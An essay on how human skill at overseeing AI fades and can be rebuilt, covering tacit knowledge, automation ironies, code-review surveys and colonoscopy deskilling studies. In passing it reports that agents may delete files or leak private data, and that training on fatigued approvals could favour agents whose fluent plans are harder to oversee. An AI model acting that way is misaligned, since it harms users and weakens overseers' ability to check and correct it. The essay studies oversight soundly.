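# Rebuilding human skill at overseeing AI after it has been lost

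## Why might people need to rebuild their skill at overseeing AI?

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system does, with the ability to correct, stop or overrule it. Radiologists do this when they review an AI system's reading of a scan, as do programmers when they review code an AI system wrote. Both rely on expertise they gained mostly by doing the job themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of such jobs, so people who have this expertise may lose it, and their successors may never develop it.

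Suppose AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, write changes to safety-critical software, and a team of people reviews them. An automated analysis service does most of the detailed checking, and does it well. The reviewers read its findings, query a few and approve the change. Months can go by without any of them tracing a fault to its cause unaided. Then the service goes down, or somebody redesigns part of the software in a way the service cannot analyse. The updates keep coming, and the team's written policy is for experienced staff to check them by hand.

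Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, open with a case much like this one and point out that neither the policy nor the team's good record with the automated checking service running shows whether people can still find errors without it. The relevant measure is the team's unaided detection, the share of errors people find when the service is unavailable. Retraining that starts when the service fails cannot protect decisions the team makes before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan allow that a team may need very little human skill in reserve if it can hold back every change until the service returns, or if it has another good check to fall back on.

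### How much of the work AI already does

Using AI to review code is already common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. About 82 percent had used AI to review code, and most of those used it at least half the time. Asked how AI had affected the quality of their reviews, 78 percent said it had improved it and 4 percent said it had worsened it. A few companies have gone further. StrongDM's instructions to its agents, for example, forbid human review.

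Code review also teaches programmers. Juniors learn from seniors' comments, and seniors keep up with code that other people write. Developers' answers about this function were more negative. Sixty-two percent agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted programming, while 19 percent disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. One interviewee felt like "a pass through" between colleagues and their language models. Respondents split almost evenly on whether review still helped them understand the codebase. These are perceptions from a single company that was rushing to adopt AI, so they cannot establish that anyone's skill has declined, but they do suggest that programmers are learning less from code review, one of the ordinary ways they learn to judge code.

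Records of reviewers' behavior suggest something similar. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent. Better agents could explain part of that change, though the approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. The findings are also about effort, and reviewers who have stopped looking closely may still have the skill to do so.

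Many programmers worry that putting in less effort will erode their skill. In the online discussions that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analyses, they describe a loop in which people who write less code and review it more shallowly get less practice, and so become worse at reviewing the next batch. Some of the same programmers think that reading AI-written code makes people better at spotting subtle bugs, and opinions alone can't show which view is right.

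### What an overseer has to be able to do

"Oversight" can mean anything from clicking "approve" to shutting down a plant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, offers a working definition. Oversight of an AI system is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because it is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint overseers and train them.

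Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. This can fail if the relevant information doesn't reach the overseer, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads it. To act on the information, the overseer also needs a workable intervention, the authority and skill to carry it out, the willingness to use it, and a correct understanding of the situation.

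When the software team's analysis service fails, the team loses some information but still has the code, the test results and the logs. Reviewers also keep their authority to block any change. But the team may lack the ability to notice that something in the code is wrong and work out what it means. Without that ability, reviewers would have no good grounds for using their authority.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, people take over when the AI system fails. In error detection, they catch its mistakes and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people and the system together outperform either alone. For a team out of practice, the order of difficulty may well be reversed, because the team could do excellent work alongside the system but be unable to take over when it fails.

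Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and another article requires the organisations that use them to assign that oversight to competent people. As Gan and Gan note, the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI performs the routine work.

### Why the skill is hard to write down

Documenting what the experts know would only partly protect against losing it, because much of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words and passes on mostly through practice and contact. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

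Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how, and who may even hold a mistaken theory about it. Diagnosis is similar. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a medical student can't use the list until she has learned to apply it at the bedside, which takes practice under a teacher. Recognising a person is another example. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi thought such skills could be taught. Breaking a skill into its parts can help a learner, but the learner must still discover how to put the parts together.

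An experienced reviewer told Newman and colleagues that an AI system had obviously written one change, because "this just isn't how we do things".

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or because it hasn't occurred to them that the listener needs to know. A typical example is the unrecorded reason for an odd design decision in a program. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by applying this formula, though a fast enough robot might. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language or the understanding that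 lets a cyclist ride in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins adds the example of a master baker, whose work machines can largely take over, except for judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

Most real skills mix these kinds of knowledge. Code review involves little somatic knowledge and a good deal of relational and collective knowledge. This matters for rebuilding the skill because Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee a way to do so for collective knowledge. Even knowledge that people could make explicit may go unwritten. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories had already made to work. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned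 something crucial from personal contact, and much of it was relational knowledge that somebody could have written down.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical article on Collins's book, objects that his account shifts from describing what a person knows to describing the task itself. It argues that whether a cyclist's knowledge is tacit should not depend on whether a robot can ride a bicycle by following a formula. The objection seems right, and it matters for oversight because a machine may perform an entire task, and engineers may even have specified every step, without any living person knowing how to do it.

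### Bainbridge's ironies

This concern is much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate a process partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

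Operators who take over from an automated system need skills they have stopped practising. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has only been watching may now handle the plant like a novice, and will struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Since operators take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. People retain little from classroom teaching if they don't also practise.

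Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep full attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. The software team has the same problem because it relies on its analysis service as an alarm.

Not everything about plant operators applies to code reviewers. An operator may have only minutes or seconds to respond, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Code reviewers usually have longer, although in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42 percent felt more pressure to review quickly than before AI-assisted programming, while 13 percent felt less. Losing quick reactions is probably a minor problem for reviewers, but losing working knowledge is a significant one.

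Bainbridge reported some concern, though not a finding, that the automated plants of the day, which former manual operators ran, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. This explains how an automated system can look safe for years. Its first supervisors bring skills from the old job that the new job does not teach. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

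In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws together evidence from many kinds of automation, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. They add that people who learn a task while working with an agent may never develop the foundations of expertise in it.

### Three kinds of loss

People often call all of this deskilling, but the word runs together losses that may need quite different remedies.

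Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the weakening of a skill a person already had because a machine now does the work that kept it up. A reviewer who diagnosed faults by hand for ten years but has hardly done so since is deskilled. Doctors may lose skill in the same way. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a study in which endoscopists who were used to AI assistance found fewer precancerous growths without it. A deskilled person at least has some skill to refresh, and may remember what good work felt like.

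Never-skilling happens when newcomers never acquire a skill because automation has removed the work that taught it. A programmer who joined the team after the agents arrived might miss the same error as a veteran whose skill has faded, and a test that day could not distinguish the two, but the newcomer would have to learn the skill for the first time rather than refresh it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, quotes a warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI use may stunt the skills junior engineers need to validate AI-written code. It also cites payroll data in which employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. These data do not measure skill, and AI may not be the whole cause of the fall, but fewer young developers in work means fewer learning on the job.

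The last and most serious loss is a break in the transmission chain, in which each generation learns a skill from the one before. This happens when the veterans leave before anyone has learned from them. People who want the skill back then have only documents, machines and their own experiments to learn from, and any knowledge the group held collectively may be lost. Animal culture, the behaviour that a group shares and passes on by social learning, can be lost in the same way when the experienced animals die.

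One team could go through all of this within a single career. While its veterans are rusty but still employed, they can practise again and then teach others, so a manager who acts at that stage has choices that a successor may not. It is still unclear whether people can reverse each of these losses, how fast and by what means. Practice may well be enough for a rusty reviewer, but we cannot assume it would be enough for a team whose last expert has left. Evidence on that case has to come largely from fields other than AI, because AI agents have not been writing software long enough for everyone who learned to do it without them to have left the workforce.

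## Must a person be able to do the work in order to check it?

Losing the ability to do a job would matter much less if people could still check the work, and sometimes they can. Anyone with a computer can confirm that two very large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding those two numbers took months. Diners can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. For AI-written code, deskilling is a serious worry if reviewers depend on their own experience of writing and fixing code, but a minor one if they can review it without that experience.

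### Basketball players and the people who watch them

Sport allows a fairly direct test, because many people watch a game closely without playing it. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten players from the Italian professional league with ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Everyone watched short films of free throws, half of which went in. The researchers cut each film off at one of ten points, ranging from before the ball left the shooter's hand to when it was close to the basket. Participants then pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

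Players answered correctly in 67 percent of trials, watchers in 44 percent and students in 40 percent. The players' advantage was greatest early in the shot, when the only clues were in the shooter's body. Watchers gave a wrong answer 17 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for players and 10 percent for students. When "don't know" answers are excluded, players were right about 95 percent of the time, students 80 percent and watchers 72 percent. Years of watching may have made people more willing to give an answer without making them more accurate, although with groups this small the differences between watchers and students could be due to chance.

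In a second experiment, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured the response in participants' hand and forearm muscles as they watched. The hand muscle responded more strongly to shots that were going to miss, but only in the players and only when the film stopped as the ball left the shooter's hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only bodily cue that distinguished misses from successful shots. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that players predict whether a shot will go in partly with the same system they use to take one.

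However, not all the watchers had learned only by watching. The coaches were former players who had stopped playing about nine years earlier on average. Perhaps players become worse at judging play after they retire, which would be a bad sign for reviewers who are out of practice, or perhaps the coaches had never been as good as the professionals. We can't tell which from this study because it pools the coaches with the journalists.

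Later results are mixed. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, had 88 men judge whether basketball shots would go "in" or "out", with no "don't know" option. College players did no better than non-athletes until the ball was falling towards the basket, when they scored 71 percent against 59 percent. Li and Feng suspect that the "don't know" option in the earlier study explains part of its result, since novices may have used it where players were willing to guess. Their own study showed still pictures, six per second, which may have hidden the cues that professionals use. In rugby, *Kicking in or kicking out?* found that people's own playing skill predicted how well they foresaw the outcome of an action, while their viewing experience did not. Studies of gymnastics judges disagree. *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* found that judges who could perform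 the skill themselves judged no better than those who could not, but that judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one.

So doing a task can teach people to see things that watching it does not, at least when they have under a second to decide and most of the relevant knowledge is bodily. A code reviewer has more time, can run the program and can ask questions. The sports results make it plausible that practice helps reviewers too, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps.

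### The argument from AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes mental skills that need practice. An agent may delete files or send out private data while it works, and some of those actions are irreversible, so inspecting the finished product can be too late. The overseer has to keep track of a plan with many steps, notice which step is out of place and foresee where it will lead. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because this task requires solid knowledge of the domain, which people lose as agents take over the work.

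They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate AI systems. Overseers who are tired or out of practice tend to approve whatever reads fluently, so training may favor agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. Such agents are harder to oversee, so developers learn even less from the next round of approvals.

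Much of the support for this argument comes from research on operators who had to take over a running system. Those operators clearly need to know their domain, but that is not quite the same as being able to do its work. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who rely too heavily on an agent when it writes in a programming language that is new to them. These developers may lack practice in the language, or they may not know it well enough to read it critically.

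### Judging a field from the inside without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think that a person can understand a field's work without being able to do it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' conversation. It doesn't enable them to do the work, but Collins and Evans claim that it can give them an understanding as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) points out that peer review in science already relies on it.

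Collins was his own main test case. For about a decade from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly every conference on gravitational-wave physics, although he could not do a calculation in the field or help to build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins. The test excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers had edited the answers to hide differences of style.

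A second test, in 2015, came closer to oversight because participants also marked one another's answers. Gravitational-wave physicists gave their own colleagues an average of 27 points out of 32 and gave Collins 25. They gave astronomers and astrophysicists who worked in the same department only 19, and two social scientists 17. Collins gave the physicists 23, the astronomers 13 and the social scientists 11, so he could tell good answers from poor ones. Two other social scientists, who did not know the field, gave every group between 17 and 20.

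This is decent evidence that a person can assess technical answers without being able to do the research behind them. It also suggests that scientific training in a neighbouring field is a poor substitute for immersion. But it concerns one unusually persistent man, and marking short answers is easier than finding an error that nobody has pointed out.

Collins's expertise also faded. By 2015 he was attending about one meeting a year. On a question about building detectors underground, he was convinced that the physicists were wrong until he discovered that their understanding had changed over the previous decade and his had not. He thought he could fill gaps like that with a short conversation. He found it much harder to recover a sense of whom to take seriously. When a possible detection prompted a flood of emails that September, he knew something about only 20 of the 45 people writing, whereas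 a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40.

Collins and Evans say that a person can gain interactional expertise, or fluency in the language of a practice, without practising, but that a society cannot develop such a language unless some of its members do the work. They suggest that the language would decline or become distorted without contact with practitioners, though they admit that this idea needs testing. If they are right, a software company could employ some good reviewers who have never programmed for a living, as long as other people there still do, but the whole profession could not consist of such reviewers, because newcomers would have no practitioners to learn the language from.

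### What a proof checker can take over

Mathematicians can check some work without practice or immersion. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. People can therefore trust a proof that is far too long for any human to follow, regardless of who or what wrote it.

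People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, and the mistakes can be simple. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A user who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Similarly, if a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting routine always returns a list in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if that requirement is missing.

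Turning a problem into a formal statement may itself take expertise. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that experts had to formalise the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad for two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together did well enough for a silver medal. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard working entirely in natural language. The problems no longer needed translating, but the proof checker Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary prose, so somebody had to grade the answers.

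AI systems can write formal statements too, so a person only has to read them, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. This reduces the human expertise needed. But much of what overseers care about has no formal statement. For example, it would be hard to write one for the requirement that a nurse should understand a warning message at three in the morning.

### How people check AI's work today

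Most people who check AI-written code have no complete specification to rely on and often lack the time to read everything. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced with coding agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers' oversight started well before review. They set limits on the agent in advance and worked out a plan with it, then monitored it as it ran and reviewed its output.

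The developers found agent-written code difficult to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same interviews, add that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggle to fix even simple faults. Code can pass its tests and still be broken, and knowing what the tests fail to cover takes more skill than seeing that they passed. Twelve of the developers worked at the same large company as the researchers, and all of them were heavy users, so the study can't show how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

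Other developers differ widely in how much code they read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) includes accounts from one who still reviews every line and another who reads little code and relies on manual testing and reviews by agents. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) handed review to agents more than any other supervisory task, but kept some supervision for themselves so that they would still understand the work. Some also reviewed code after several rounds of agent review because, they said, "agents and humans catch different types of errors". If that is true, human reviewers could be worth having even when agents are better overall.

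Deciding which research is worth doing is a harder kind of checking, because there are no tests to run. Suppose somebody asked AI models and people to pick the better of two research proposals, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The labels would be opinions. Even if the people did better than the models, nobody could tell from the results whether that was because they had done research or because they had spent years discussing it.

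Oversight is also becoming more demanding as agents take on longer tasks. According to figures that Margondai and colleagues cite, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long a task takes a person. Longer tasks have more steps for an overseer to follow, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents already produce steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

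### Will the old skills be obsolete anyway?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that machines should take over code review from people, because agents can now serve every purpose of it at lower cost. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best systems went from solving under 2 percent to over 70 percent in roughly two years. Human reviewers were never very reliable at catching deep logical faults. Now that agents can write more code than anyone can read, Monperrus thinks compulsory human review creates a queue and ends in rubber-stamping. He proposes that independent agents review the code and call in a person when they are uncertain or when the risk passes a set threshold.

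Research on earlier tools gives this view some support. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They suggest that generative AI may differ because it can compose the whole piece of work, whereas a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the student to decide what to calculate. They regard it as an open question whether this difference changes the outcome.

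Monperrus may well be right about routine changes, but would still have humans approve high-risk changes, novel architecture and code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. These include some of the hardest changes to judge, and reviewers would come to them without the practice that easier ones used to provide. Bainbridge made the same complaint about plant operators. Monperrus concedes that tacit knowledge may stop spreading through a team and recommends pair programming and mentorship to preserve it, but these work only while some people still have that knowledge to pass on.

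Agents may also share blind spots. If one family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer could miss the writer's mistakes. Monperrus proposes using several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and requiring them to agree. This helps to the extent that their errors differ. To find out whether they do, a company needs evidence besides the agents' own reports. It could wait for failures in use, but for safety-critical software it would be better to have people who can find faults unaided.

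Another version of the objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that training on human preferences alone will produce aligned systems, since people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

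Not every old skill is worth saving. A reviewer who has forgotten the exact syntax of a command can look it up and still oversee the work almost as well.

### Which oversight tasks need which skills

Hands-on skill matters most when a person must take over from an AI system, because the overseer then has to do the work. It probably matters a great deal in diagnosis too. A reviewer who is tracing a strange failure to its cause, or deciding whether an agent's odd step is a mistake or a clever move, must predict how a system will respond to changes. If Bainbridge was right, people learn to do this largely by making changes themselves. Someone who has learned through immersion among practitioners, as Collins describes, might also manage some diagnosis, as long as there are still practitioners to learn from. Nobody appears to have compared such people with working programmers at finding faults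 in AI-written code, so we can only infer how much practice diagnosis requires.

A person can judge the aims of the work without being able to do it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a military system that correctly identifies enemy combatants as lawful targets but misses moral reasons not to attack them. They argue that no rulebook can capture the judgment this requires, and that machines therefore lack it. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because modern AI systems learn from examples and don't need written rules. A better reason to leave such decisions with people is that the aims are theirs and somebody must answer for the result. A commander can decide that an attack would be wrong without being able to do the target-recognition system's job, though she needs some idea of the mistakes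 it tends to make. Similarly, a hospital's managers can decide how many false alarms are tolerable without being able to read a scan. They need experience of making such decisions and living with the consequences, which they can still get when the technical work is automated.

A formal check can replace human checking wherever people can state the requirement completely. For example, it can establish that a proof follows from its assumptions, or that a program never reads a file it has no permission to read. Losing the human skill to do these checks does little harm while the checker is available and covers the case. Writing the requirement still takes a clear idea of what people want and enough experience of faulty programs to guess how one might satisfy the requirement as written and still fail.

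Most oversight jobs mix these tasks. For example, when the software team loses its analysis service, its managers can still decide which updates are urgent and how much risk to accept, and the team can still run any formal checks that do not depend on the service. But for changes those checks do not cover, the team needs someone who can read unfamiliar code and find the faults in it.

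## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

Nobody appears to have tested this properly. Researchers would have to give an AI system to a random half of a large group of skilled workers for several years, and occasionally switch it off to see how well everyone managed without it. The closest evidence is a disputed study of Polish doctors, whose findings later studies have not clearly confirmed. There are also many short experiments on learners and a longer record from airline pilots.

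### Relying on a tool too much

People using AI can miss errors even if they have lost no skill. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to overlook problems that an imperfect aid does not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan, found that experts show the bias too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) in which wrong advice from an AI system led both novice physicians and experienced radiologists to make more misdiagnoses than they did with no advice.

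The simplest way to tell automation bias from lost skill is to test reviewers with the tool switched off. Reviewers who were only deferring to the tool should do as well as they did before using it, while those who have lost skill will do worse. The distinction matters because practice should help people who have lost skill, but may do little for those who could have found the error and didn't look.

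People who are used to a tool pointing out problems may keep waiting for it to do so after it is gone. On a test, this habit looks the same as lost skill, though it might wear off within days. Much of the argument about the Polish doctors is over whether they had lost skill or only had this habit.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use the measure to judge quality. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

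Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced one of these systems in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system's arrival, when the doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

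Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors, but it rose for four doctors.

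It is less clear that the doctors missed anything dangerous. They found 0.54 adenomas per examination before AI and 0.43 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Margondai and colleagues, summarising a published critique by Ahmad, think this is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. That seems too strong, because advanced adenomas tend to be larger, and a doctor who was losing skill would probably miss the small ones first. Advanced adenomas were also so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

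### What else could have lowered the detection rate?

The patients examined after AI arrived were a little younger than the earlier ones, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but they could not adjust for missing information, such as the reason for the examination, which was not recorded for more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had an examination without AI. She also notes that the doctors' overall detection rate without AI, 25.7 percent, was low by the standards of the United States, where the target is 35 percent.

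Workload is another possible explanation. The centres did 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors on a busier schedule may have been rushed or tired. But Poland had suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been doing these colonoscopies in place of screening ones, and may have been no busier than before. Even so, a different group of patients began arriving partway through the study, at almost the same time as the AI was introduced.

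The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Doctors inspect the bowel while slowly withdrawing the camera, and they find less when they hurry. Without those times, nobody can tell whether the doctors looked less carefully or for less time.

On days with AI, the same doctors had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, which was higher than on days without it but lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse from using it. It is just as possible that something unrelated to skill, such as patients having fewer growths, lowered the rates both with and without AI, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

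Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since a centre that has had a lucky three months is likely to do worse in the next three. This can explain why rates fell more at those centres than at the others, but it does not explain well why they fell at all four.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead. A change of habit seems the most plausible account of deskilling. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when AI was marking growths for them. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal, inferred that doctors with AI stop searching systematically and wait for a cue, "looking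 for AI markings and not for polyps". A doctor could easily keep that habit when the system is off.

In another letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor with AI might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues do not consider this shift harmful in itself, but say it becomes unsafe if the hospital fails to maintain the skills it will need when the system is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and that doctors do some of their routine work with the system off.

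Automation bias in the strict sense can't explain the Polish result, because on days without AI the doctors had no advice to follow. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agreed that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which the study did not count and which are harder to spot than ordinary adenomas.

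The difference between a lost skill and a changed habit matters when rebuilding a skill. A doctor who has stopped searching might start again after a week of examinations without AI, but one who no longer recognises a flat, pale growth would need to see many of them. Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors any further, so we cannot tell from their data whether the doctors had lost a skill or changed a habit.

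### Colonoscopy studies with different results

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did follow doctors after they gave up AI. Its 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the trial aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, rather than those that found an adenoma. Doctors can record such a growth without waiting for a laboratory.

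The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, and then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the loss may be temporary and may end when doctors stop using AI. The trial can't confirm this. Nobody measured the Norwegian doctors' unaided work during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, which suggests that they hardly relied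 on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors also includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

A larger Japanese study also seems reassuring at first. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre from 2021 to 2023, after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched for the patients' characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with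 low rates stayed about the same.

However, a letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to other figures from the same study. Doctors without AI found significantly more of the larger and more dangerous growths, and their rate of finding invasive cancer was more than double the rate with AI. According to the letter, AI may distract doctors by drawing their eyes to trivial growths. This would be a failure of attention while the tool is on, and would not show that anyone had lost skill. The study was not randomised, so an unmeasured difference between the patients could also explain the results.

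*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. It is plausible that doctors who use AI on some days look less carefully on the days they work without it. It is much less certain that they lose the underlying ability.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio to learn it. Trio is a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the programmers as mostly junior, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

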